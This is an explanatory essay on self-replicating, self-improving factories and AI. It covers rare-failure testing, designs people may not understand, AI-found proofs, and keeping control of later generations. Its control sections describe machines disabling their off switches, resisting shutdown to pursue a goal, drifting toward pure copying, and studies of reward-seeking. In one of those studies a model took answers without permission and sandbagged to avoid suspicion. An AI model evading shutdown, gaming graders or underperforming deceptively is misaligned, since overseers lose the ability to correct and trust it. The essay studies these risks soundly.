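Rare failures are especially slow to find. Müller and colleagues point out that people can test very complex systems only by watching how they behave, which can miss rare catastrophic failures. To be 95 percent sure that something fails less than once in n years of operation, testers need about 3n years of operation without a failure. If an acid tank must not burst more than once in 1,000 years, they need about 3,000 years of operation without a burst. Testing one tank would take ten times as long as the whole thought experiment, but testing 1,000 tanks at once would take three years.

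Testing many copies at once does not help if the fault takes years to develop. If the wall of an acid tank corrodes through after 20 years, a thousand new tanks will all look safe after three. Hotter or stronger acid can speed up the test, but may also cause damage that would never occur in normal use. A population of factories that doubles every year grows about a millionfold in 20 years, and every factory built to the new design has the same weak tank. To guard against this, the machine would have to keep some old designs in use or wait longer before copying new ones, and either would slow its evolution.

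The common claim is therefore true only by some measures. The table includes the hypothetical factory that improves by 10 percent a year and the copying times from the growth calculations.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity (Freitas) | All computers over a century, one brain over a billion years | Machines 1 to 10 million times faster |
| Physical power (Freitas) | Human tools over 1,000 years, dinosaurs over 10 to 100 million | Tools 10,000 to 100,000 times faster |
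| Generations needed to adapt (Lo and Zhao) | Directed search with learning, selection alone | Directed search about 23 times faster |
| Rate of change in darwins | Computer memory over a century, selection experiments over a few years | Memory about 4 times faster |
| Improvement per year | The hypothetical factory, Lenski's bacteria over 20 years | Factory about 4 times faster |
| Time to double in number | A factory in a year, a cyanobacterium in 1.9 hours | Factory about 4,600 times slower |

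## Whether its designs could exceed human understanding

An engineer who visited one of the factories after three centuries of redesign might not be able to work out how it runs. That could happen for several reasons:

- Nobody has studied the design. A short explanation may exist, but no one has looked for it.
- The design is too large for one mind. People can follow any part of it but cannot hold the whole.
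- The design works by effects that no available theory covers, so engineers can measure what it does but their models do not predict it.
- The design uses concepts that people cannot form, as a dog cannot form the concept of a prime number.

Some real designs have been hard to understand because no one had studied them, because they were too large, or because the theory was missing. People have usually made progress on such problems by working at them. Philosophers disagree about whether any concept is permanently beyond human understanding.

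### A circuit that depended on its chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit that no engineer would have drawn. It had to tell apart two tones, at 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. Thompson used a chip whose wiring depends on a string of bits loaded from a computer. The circuit could use only a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip, which takes 1,800 bits to set up.

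The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, played it tones for roughly five seconds and scored the output. It then bred 50 new strings from the better ones, with random changes. After about 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the circuit separated the tones almost perfectly.

This was surprising because the circuit had no clock. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the tones lasts roughly 100,000 times as long, so an engineer would normally add a timing part. To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held cells at a constant value and watched the output. About two thirds of the 100 cells were unnecessary. A few of the others had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them constant. He suspected that they influenced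 their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

Digital circuit theory failed here because it treats every cell only as a switch. General physics covers stray fields and supply voltages, but nobody had a model of this piece of silicon that was detailed enough to use. In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published an analysis tracing how loops of cells produce the decision just after each pulse of the tone ends, but they could not say for certain which physical effect registers how long the pulse lasted. So people understand the circuit much better than the popular story suggests, though not completely.

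A self-replicating factory could not rely much on effects like these. The circuit worked only within a range of about 10°C, the same range in which it had evolved, and it did worse in another corner of the same chip. In von Neumann's scheme, the offspring inherits only what is on the tape, which does not include the quirks of one piece of silicon. Thompson later tested each candidate on several chips at different temperatures and got circuits that tolerated such differences. A factory would have to do the same, because its designs must work in every copy. Such testing favours stable effects, which existing theory is more likely to cover, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the result.

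### Antennas and radio chips

Evolution has also produced strange designs from well-understood physics. In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, the Space Technology 5 mission, with antennas that look like bent paper clips. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and their colleagues had evolved them on computers. Each candidate was a list of commands to extend or turn a wire, and a simulator calculated how well the resulting shape would send and receive. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas had an efficiency of 93 percent, compared with 38 percent for a pair of conventional spiral antennas. When the mission's orbit changed, the team evolved a new antenna in about a month.

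The simulator used Maxwell's equations, the standard laws of electromagnetism, and the real antennas behaved much as it predicted. The engineers knew that other angles had scored worse, but they had no other reason for each bend that they could reuse in the next antenna. Someone could probably find out more by studying the shape, but NASA did not need to because the antenna worked.

In December 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, published a similar method for chips that handle very high radio frequencies. Engineers usually build the metal structures on such chips from a small stock of familiar shapes and adjust the dimensions. The new method divides the metal layer into small squares and uses a program to choose which ones to fill. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows 2^400 layouts, a number with 121 digits. Fully simulating the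 candidates would be far too slow, so the team trained a neural network to predict how a layout will behave. With the network, the search takes minutes.

The layouts look random, and some performed better than standard ones. Sengupta said that people "cannot really understand them". He also said that human designers still have to correct the program's mistakes.

Sengupta's remark is true in a limited sense. Maxwell's equations apply to these chips too, and a computer can calculate the current in every square. But engineers understand an ordinary circuit through its parts, each of which has a function, such as blocking high frequencies or amplifying a signal. In the new layouts, hundreds of squares act together and can't be grouped into parts with separate functions, so an engineer can check the calculation but can't give a simpler explanation of how the circuit works.

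### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The chess program AlphaZero is a better test of whether people can come to understand a machine's ideas, because it learned by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find knowledge in AlphaZero that people lacked and teach it to them.

The researchers treated a concept as a pattern in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network calculates for each position. Their method looks for the simplest pattern that fits the plan AlphaZero chose. They kept a pattern only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if they could teach it to another program that did not have the concept.

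The patterns that passed became chess puzzles. In one of them, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup the pieces on the queen's side, which is the only plan that keeps the advantage. Four top grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better at finding such moves. Their comments suggested that they understood the plans rather than just copying them. The study, published in the journal PNAS in 2025, concludes that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "not beyond human grasp".

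That conclusion is fair for the concepts in the puzzles, although the study tested only four players and some of the gain may have come from practice. More seriously, the method finds only concepts that the network stores in a simple (linear) form, and then discards any that another program cannot learn. If AlphaZero had ideas that people cannot form, the method might well have missed or discarded them. The study does show that an idea can be new to the best players in the world, after centuries of human chess, and still be learnable from examples.

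### Proofs that people can follow

In mathematics, a computer can settle whether a proof is correct, which makes it easier to see how far human understanding lags behind verification. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) divides solving a problem into five stages. Somebody finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and eventually they work it into the field's standard theory in its best form. AI has especially sped up finding and verifying proofs, and Tao expects "proof indigestion" at the later stages. A website that collects Paul Erdős's problems already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, and in many cases no expert has volunteered to check them. Some of the people who submitted them have said they are not qualified to do so. These proofs are not understood because experts have not studied them, and many may be easy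 to follow.

Some AI ideas get through all the early stages quickly. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem, and computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Khanna, Putterman and Song verified, simplified and clarified those ideas, so specialists can now read the algorithm.

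Number theorists have done the same with a more difficult result, a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" that was among the manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026. The hypothesis is a weaker version of the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked through the proof within two weeks. Two of them, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered some of the techniques it uses. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one relies on previously hidden connections between old concepts.

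People can also verify more than they understand. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its proof, by about a hundred mathematicians, fills some 15,000 pages and was too large for one person to grasp long before AI. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, turned it into a computer-checked proof in 24 days. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Mathematicians can now be more certain of the theorem, but no one learns the proof just from knowing that it passed the check.

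### How well people follow the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function whose zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, and there was no written paper. The next day the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that the steps were valid. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes further checks, in which an independently written program went through nearly 1.5 million definitions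 and theorems and found no errors.

Mathematicians were therefore sure of the result within about a day, but few could say anything about why it was true. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge had worked with Claude throughout, but said it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

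According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, only one of the proof's code files contained comments, so readers had little help in following it. The final argument takes up just 6.6 percent of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Volunteers using automatic tools could remove only about 8 percent of the proof. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then rewrote it with Claude in a few days.

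| Version | Date in November 2026 | Size | What it offers a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 20 | about 17 million lines in 175,187 files | almost no explanation |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 22 | 265 pages | ordinary mathematical language, but with gaps |
| Sernau's readable edition | 25 | about 300,000 lines of code in 801 files | notes and a guide to the files |
| Sernau's compact edition | 25 | about 76,000 lines of code in 792 files | as little code as possible |

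The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original, so most of the original's length had little to do with the theorem's difficulty. Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this number a joke, put the length at 60,000 pages, and guessed that most of the material would turn out to be unnecessary. At the same number of lines per page, the compact edition would fill about 300 pages, although its lines are probably denser.

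Michael Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, gives the best idea of how much of the proof people can now follow. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves, and one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. The theorem is not in doubt, because a computer has checked the whole proof, but a reader of the guide still has to trust the computer for those thirteen hypotheses.

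People are starting to understand the proof. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge for a talk about it, as Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks finding the main ideas could still take years, according to a summary of his view in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

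So far nobody has found a concept in the proof that people cannot form. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern theories in two advanced areas of number theory and geometry. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* classified the proof's steps using 35 fields of mathematics. It found steps in 12 of those fields, and 29 percent of the links joined different fields. Both figures were higher than for any of the four other proofs on the map. Zador is not a mathematician and the sorting was automatic, so the numbers are rough, but they fit what the experts say. The proof is hard to follow because it is large, new and unusually broad.

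This is weaker evidence about the factory's designs than it may seem, because Claude learned mathematics from human writing and so naturally thinks in human concepts. A machine that had worked by itself for three centuries might have formed many concepts of its own, as AlphaZero did in chess.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Riemann code is not a proof, because a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Mathematicians have good reason to care, since insight is much of what they want from a proof. But the factory's furnaces would melt ore whether or not anyone understood them.

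### Deutsch against McGinn

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, holds that people can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) goes roughly like this:

1. A universal computer can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory.
2. A person with enough time, pencils and paper can do so too.
3. All thinking is computation, including the thinking of a more intelligent machine.
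4. So such a machine may have more speed and memory than a person, but it has no ability of a different kind.
5. People can add to their speed and memory with tools, so whatever the machine understands, people can come to understand.

Deutsch adds that something whose explanation only other beings could grasp would be no different from magic to people, and he sees no more reason to believe in it than in magic.

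The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) that minds have fixed limits. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys cannot grasp the concept of an electron, and the human brain also evolved, so it would be strange if human minds alone had no such limits. McGinn's main example is consciousness. People know their own consciousness by introspection and the brain by observation, and he argued that neither method can reveal the property that connects the two. This property would be entirely natural, and a different kind of mind might find it simple.

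The comparison with monkeys is weaker than it looks. A monkey can't ask what an electron is, whereas people can state the problem of consciousness, invent notation and instruments to study it, and pass partial answers on to others. People have also learned to reason about curved space and infinities of different sizes, which were no use to their ancestors. Still, they may be unable to understand the answers to some of the questions they can ask.

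Deutsch's argument has a gap too. A clerk with enough paper could work through AlphaZero's arithmetic by hand and produce its moves without learning anything about chess. Universality guarantees that the clerk can compute the moves, but not that the clerk will understand why they are good. Deutsch believes that people reach understanding by guessing explanations and criticizing them, and that this process has no built-in limit. He may be right, but this is a conjecture about people that does not follow from the theorem about computers.

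It is hard to see what evidence would settle the matter. If engineers eventually understood a very strange furnace, McGinn could say it was never beyond them, and if they still didn't understand it after a hundred years, Deutsch could say they needed more time.

### When understanding takes too long

Even if Deutsch is right, people could lack the time to understand the machine's designs. NASA's estimate for the description of its lunar factory comes to 34 gigabytes. If that were ordinary text, an engineer who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 190 years to read it once. A thousand engineers could divide it up and finish in ten weeks, but each would have read only a thousandth of it. The factory might also produce a new version every year, and understanding the version from two centuries earlier would be of little use.

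Zador suggests that people feel they understand something when they have a theory of it small enough to run in their heads. Nobody understands a large system by reading all of it, so understanding the factory's designs would depend on whether they have such theories. Most strings of bits do not, since fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits. Working designs are far from random, but Thompson's circuit and the bends of the antenna suggest that nothing about blind variation keeps them tidy.

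Directed redesign should produce tidier machines, because a designer has to predict what a change will do, and that is much easier when the machine's parts have separate jobs. So a factory that redesigns itself on purpose probably has a theory of how it works, which it could explain to people.

The machine's explanations could mislead people even if it didn't mean to deceive them. Leo Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which the company released both in Lean and as a written argument. They found that the two versions do not correspond, so someone who studied the written one would not learn the argument the computer had checked. Tao points to a subtler problem, which is that AI polishing can make the routine and difficult steps of a text look equally easy. Human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful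 lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers use these to judge where to slow down.

AI can also help people check what they read. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it was posted, Vakil noted that several people had found problems in it with help from AI models. Such help would shorten the delay, but people would then depend on one machine to understand another.

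### Predicting a design without understanding it

People often know what a thing will do without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They knew from experience what it did and at what dose. Similarly, NASA could measure its evolved antenna on the ground and rely on it in orbit.

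People also often understand how something works without being able to predict what it will do. A programmer may understand every line of a chess program and still be unable to say what it will play next without running it. Anyone who could always predict its moves would play as well as it does. The final result is much easier to predict, because the program will almost certainly win. Similarly, in 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method for the same network problem that Khanna, Putterman and Song later worked on. They proved that no method of its general type could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they could not say how fast it was.

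Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Some complicated machines can still be predicted, and an engineer can choose a program simple enough to prove that it stops. A self-improving machine could likewise choose designs whose behavior it can prove, but it might have to give up better ones.

Predictions from experience hold only in conditions similar to those already experienced. Someone who had tested Thompson's circuit only at its usual temperature would have had no reason to expect it to fail on a hot day, but a person who knew which physical effect it used could have worked out that heat would disturb it. Understanding a design is therefore useful even when it passes its tests. The seed's descendants would spread to places with different ores and climates, and the later ones would stand among millions of other factories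 instead of on empty ground, so the behaviour of the first thousand copies might be a poor guide to that of the billionth.

A machine might instead supply, with each new furnace, a computer-checkable proof that the walls never get hotter than a certain limit. People could check the proof with a small program they trusted, without understanding the proof or the furnace. But the proof would cover only a mathematical model of the furnace, and the model could leave out something important, as the theory of digital circuits did for Thompson's chip.

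People would also have to understand what the machine had proved. Computers did nearly all the work of checking the Riemann proof, but human experts had to confirm that the formal statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis. That was fairly easy, because the statement is short and was already part of Mathlib. It would be much harder to write an equally precise statement that a factory will do no serious harm.

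## Whether people could keep control of later generations

Even if the engineers could state precisely what harm the seed must not do, and could check that it met this requirement, they would still know little about its descendants. People could lose control of those descendants in two ways. The design could drift, as altered machines copy themselves faster than the ones that do their job and displace them. A mistake in the original design could also be copied unchanged into a billion factories.

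### How fast copiers take over

Suppose a factory that did nothing but copy itself would build one copy a year. The engineers want goods as well, so every factory spends half its effort on goods and half on copying, and the number of factories grows by half each year. Then an error deletes the instruction to make goods from one factory's description. That factory and its descendants double every year. If one factory in a million has the error at the start, the ratio of altered factories to ordinary ones after t years is

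ratio = 0.000001 × (2/1.5)^t

The ratio reaches 1 after 48 years, when half of all factories make nothing for people. After 64 years, 99 percent of factories make nothing for people. Smaller advantages have the same effect but take longer. The table shows how long they take when the alteration again starts in one factory in a million.

| Yearly advantage in copying | Years until half are altered | Years until 99 percent are altered |
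|---|---|---|
| 33 percent | 48 | 64 |
| 10 percent | 145 | 193 |
| 1 percent | about 1,390 | about 1,850 |

An advantage of about 5 percent is enough to produce a majority within three centuries. This can happen even if the total number of factories stops growing, because old factories on a full site still wear out and the fastest copiers fill most of the gaps.

The NASA study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath describes this case, in which a machine neglects its other tasks to reproduce and its offspring become dominant. It then draws on evolutionary biology to predict other behaviors that would arise without anyone programming them. Machines that happened to repair their own kind and dismantle unrelated machines would leave more copies than machines that treated all others alike. Machines that faked any signal used to recognize relatives would then get repairs from machines they weren't related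 to, and machines that could detect the fakes would spread next.

No one has seen it happen in physical machines, but the parasites in Tierra, which used other programs' copying code, are a real example in software. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reports a similar worry that competition among AI systems that can copy themselves would favor those best at acquiring computing power and money. Critics quoted there think present systems show only that companies have automated a lot of coding.

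### A mistake copied perfectly

Now suppose that every copy is perfect and that the seed's goal is to make as much steel as possible. The engineers left waste out of the goal because one factory spills only a kilogram of acid a day. After thirty years of yearly doubling, a billion factories, all working as designed, spill a million tons a day.

The NASA team compared such a machine to a literal-minded bulldozer driver who, when told to drive into the parking lot, does so even if it is full of cars. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise argue that catastrophic behavior does not require hostility. Gathering resources and staying in operation help with many goals, including making steel, so a machine might gather resources or avoid being switched off even if neither is its goal. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable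 AI need not seek power.

Exact copying prevents drift, but it also preserves any mistake in the original. To correct that mistake, people need some way to change every copy, and anything that can change the copies can also introduce new errors.

### The gray goo debate

The best-known story of runaway copying comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a molecular machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion machines, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of chemicals first. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" of this kind could reduce all living things to dust within days, a danger that became known as "gray goo".

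Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast this could happen. The machine in the calculation has about 70 million atoms and can copy itself in 100 seconds. Three limits apply to it:

- Copying speed alone would allow one such machine to use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours.
- Wind would take roughly a month to carry the machines around the world from one place, but only six hours if somebody released them in 10,000 places.
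- Building each kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat. To keep the resulting warming to about 4°C, the machines would have to take about 20 months.

Faster machines would heat the Earth more and so be easier to notice. The heat limit is the most convincing of the three, because an attacker cannot get around it by releasing more machines. But it depends on the figure of 100 megajoules. If the chemistry were a thousand times more efficient, the last doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in the living things the machines consume. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and thought such machines very unlikely to arise by accident.

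An early warning helps only if people have a defense ready. Freitas expected defenders to use nanomachines as sophisticated as the attacking ones. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had objected to an earlier proposal of this kind in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He argued that the defense itself could go wrong and attack living things.

Drexler later regretted the term "grey goo". In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that images of swarming "nanobugs" had distracted the public from more serious risks. He and Chris Phoenix had just argued that a desktop factory with its tiny machines fixed in place could make the same products more simply, so nobody would have a reason to take on the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. Drexler still thought one was physically possible, but he believed the main danger was deliberate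 misuse of the technology.

This is a good argument against an accident, but a weaker one against somebody who wants a weapon. It also doesn't cover the seed, which is designed to multiply in the open. But the seed runs on ore and sunlight and takes about a year to copy itself, so people would have years to notice it, though noticing it doesn't mean they could stop it.

### Switching the machines off

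The NASA team thought a factory would be easier to switch off than a living thing. Every cell in an animal produces its own energy, but a factory gets its power from a central plant, so a radio signal from Earth could cut the supply to one factory or to all of them. The description could also include a counter that ends replication after a set number of copies.

For smaller machines, the team considered "predators" that take other machines apart. If a population of 100,000 machines would otherwise double every year, 1,000 predators that each dismantle 100 machines a year can hold it steady. If the predators start a year late, they face 200,000 machines, which build new ones twice as fast as the predators can destroy them. The predators would themselves need careful control.

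The team then asked how simple a machine could be and still find and disable its own off switch. It concluded that such a machine must at least be able to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild its own parts. A machine that lacks any of these abilities probably could not escape control, but the team left open whether having all four would be enough.

The seed has all four, because it needs them to redesign itself. Building the rules into its hardware would not help much, since a machine that can repair itself can also rewire itself. Leaving the switch out of its stored description would not hide it, because the machine could find it by inspecting itself. The machine would also need a reason to disable the switch, and a goal such as making as much steel as possible provides one, because a factory without power makes no steel.

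People might also be unwilling to use the switch. As early as 1982, the NASA report asked whether society could still unplug all its computers. If the factories supplied most of the world's steel and electricity, switching them off could itself cause a disaster.

### Whether to allow evolution at all

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben would rather prevent evolution than try to manage it. They discuss Alex Ellery's lunar machine, which could produce about two million machines in 13 generations if each machine built two copies per generation.

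Ellery and Eiben take central production seriously as an alternative, and Eiben had already proposed a version of it called EvoSphere. Robots' designs mix and vary freely in EvoSphere, but a single workshop builds all the robots, so people can stop evolution by closing the workshop while existing robots continue to work. Ellery and Eiben consider this impractical for the Moon because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication. They also consider steering evolution by choosing what counts as success, but doubt that anyone could control it fully. They write that partial control is more dangerous than none because it offers "an illusion of control".

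That goes too far, since a switch that works for fifty years gives people that long to find something better. It is still a good reason not to rely on any single restraint, and Ellery and Eiben propose several layers. Freitas and Merkle describe a similar list in the Foresight Guidelines, which nanotechnology researchers drew up in 1999 and 2000. The table combines the main proposals.

| Restraint | How it works | Weakness |
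|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting copies | Extra bits in the description reveal copying errors so that the machine can repair them | They do not prevent changes that the machine makes on purpose |
| Encrypted description | Any copying error turns the whole description into nonsense | A machine that can decode its description in order to build from it may also be able to edit it |
| Instructions from outside | The machine stores no description and builds only what a transmitter tells it to | Someone could seize the transmitter, or a machine could record the instructions |
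| Imported materials | People can withhold something the machine needs, such as salt | The machine may find a substitute, and supply depots become bottlenecks as numbers grow |
| Generation limit | A counter stops each line after a set number of copies | A line that loses its counter soon outnumbers all the others |
| No learning | Engineers fix the control circuits in advance | Printed circuits vary slightly, so each one needs some adjustment |
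| No sending of messages | Machines can receive signals but not send them to each other | Machines cannot warn each other of faults |

Error correction is the best of these at preventing accidental drift. Ellery and Eiben consider an error rate of one bit in 10^15 desirable. The description of NASA's lunar factory has 272 billion bits, so at that rate about one copy in 3,700 would contain an error, and a billion copies would include more than 270,000 altered ones. But adding layers of checking reduces errors exponentially, while the resources needed grow only in proportion to the number of layers. At one error in 10^24 bits, a billion copies would probably contain no errors.

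Engineers could therefore nearly eliminate accidental changes, as long as the checking equipment worked in every copy. But the seed also changes its description on purpose. A redesign that happens to speed up copying will spread just as an accidental change would, and error correction will preserve it.

Withholding imported materials could restrain the machine, but their cost gives its owners good reason to stop needing them, as Metzger and colleagues plan to do. Ellery and Eiben want to keep salt imports as one brake and use control of a central lunar supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroids as a second. They admit that withholding salt would not work on Mars. A self-improving machine would also look for substitutes because of the cost, so this restraint suits machines that copy themselves without improving.

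### Why a machine cannot simply prove its successor safe

The seed itself might protect its goal by giving its successor the same one, since a successor with a different goal could undo its work. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that passing on a goal in this way is surprisingly difficult for a machine that acts only on what it can prove.

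Suppose machine A takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build machine B, which is more capable but follows the same rule with the same axioms. A can't check all of B's future actions in advance, because B will think of actions that A would not. A therefore needs a general argument:

1. B will take an action only if B has proved from T that it is safe.
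2. Whatever T proves to be safe really is safe.
3. So everything B does will be safe.

A cannot prove the second step. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that if a system such as T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then it can already prove P. So T could prove the second step for every action only if it could already prove that every action was safe, in which case the rule would exclude nothing. A therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as A does, even though the successor is no less trustworthy.

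A machine can approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. If engineers started the seed 300 levels above the weakest useful axioms and each yearly version dropped one level, the levels would last three centuries. A machine that rewrote its software every week would use them up in less than six years. Later machines would also be able to prove less than earlier ones, even though they are supposed to improve.

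Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but wrote that these methods only partly solved the underlying problem. They did not solve how a machine should approve its successors when it reasons with probabilities instead of proofs, as any machine in the physical world must.

The obstacle rules out only one kind of certainty, which engineers rarely have anyway. A machine could accept a successor on strong evidence, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Over many generations, though, small risks add up. If each version has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping the goal, independently of the others, 300 versions in a row have a 74 percent chance of all keeping it. With a 99 percent chance for each version, that falls to 5 percent.

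### Traits that training favors

A system can also pass tests for the wrong reason. AI companies train models by rewarding answers that a grader, usually automated, scores highly. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI describe a way to tell them apart. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences.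 They then gave both copies a task that tempted them to break an explicit promise of honesty to finish it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate set of 14 coding tests, the documents described preferences about programming style. Models from later in training again sided more with the grader on average, while the balance between users and developers changed much less. This suggests later models had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

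The evidence comes from one training run, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. A model with safety training might behave differently. But the run shows that training can strengthen a trait nobody intended.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why such traits spread. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task for 1,000 rounds, and each success makes the strategy behind it 1 percent more common relative to the rest. A strategy that helps with only one kind of task succeeds about 10 times and becomes about 10 percent more common. A strategy that always helps becomes about 21,000 times more common. The arithmetic is the same as for the factories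 that stopped making goods. In a related toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is diverse enough.

A trait that training has selected could then pass to later models without further selection. Scribner mentions research in which some unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data. The trait may also be hard to detect, because a model that aims for graders' approval is likely to do well on safety tests. Højmark and colleagues cite a case documented by Anthropic in which a model got hold of the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

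### Slowing the loop

People would have a better chance of finding such problems if they had time to examine each generation before it helped build the next. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. His plan would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training, but it is not a general pause.

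The wait would add directly to the generation time, so it would slow a fast loop much more than a slow one. Suppose each round doubles a model's capability. If a round takes six months, adding 90 days reduces growth from a factor of 4 per year to about 2.5. If a round takes one month, the same wait reduces growth from a factor of 4,096 per year to 8. By Ord's argument, a fixed minimum time per round would also rule out singular growth, though not exponential growth.

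The benefit of the extra days would depend on the tests. Testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which makes rare failures easier to find. But 90 days of ordinary tests may not expose a model that behaves well because it predicts that it will be graded. The rule also needs to define "much stronger". Otherwise a company could avoid the wait by making ten small improvements instead of one large one.

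David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Rules about testing can favor companies that can afford a large legal staff. But the wait would mostly slow the leading companies, because they build the much stronger models.

Competition is a more serious objection. Freitas and Merkle made the general case in 2004 against giving up molecular nanotechnology, arguing that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups working on defenses. Countries would give up much less under a 90-day wait than under a ban, so more of them might accept it. But a rival that ignored the rule and improved its models every month would complete three rounds of improvement during each wait. The proposal therefore requires either a large lead over such rivals or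 an agreement that every country can verify.

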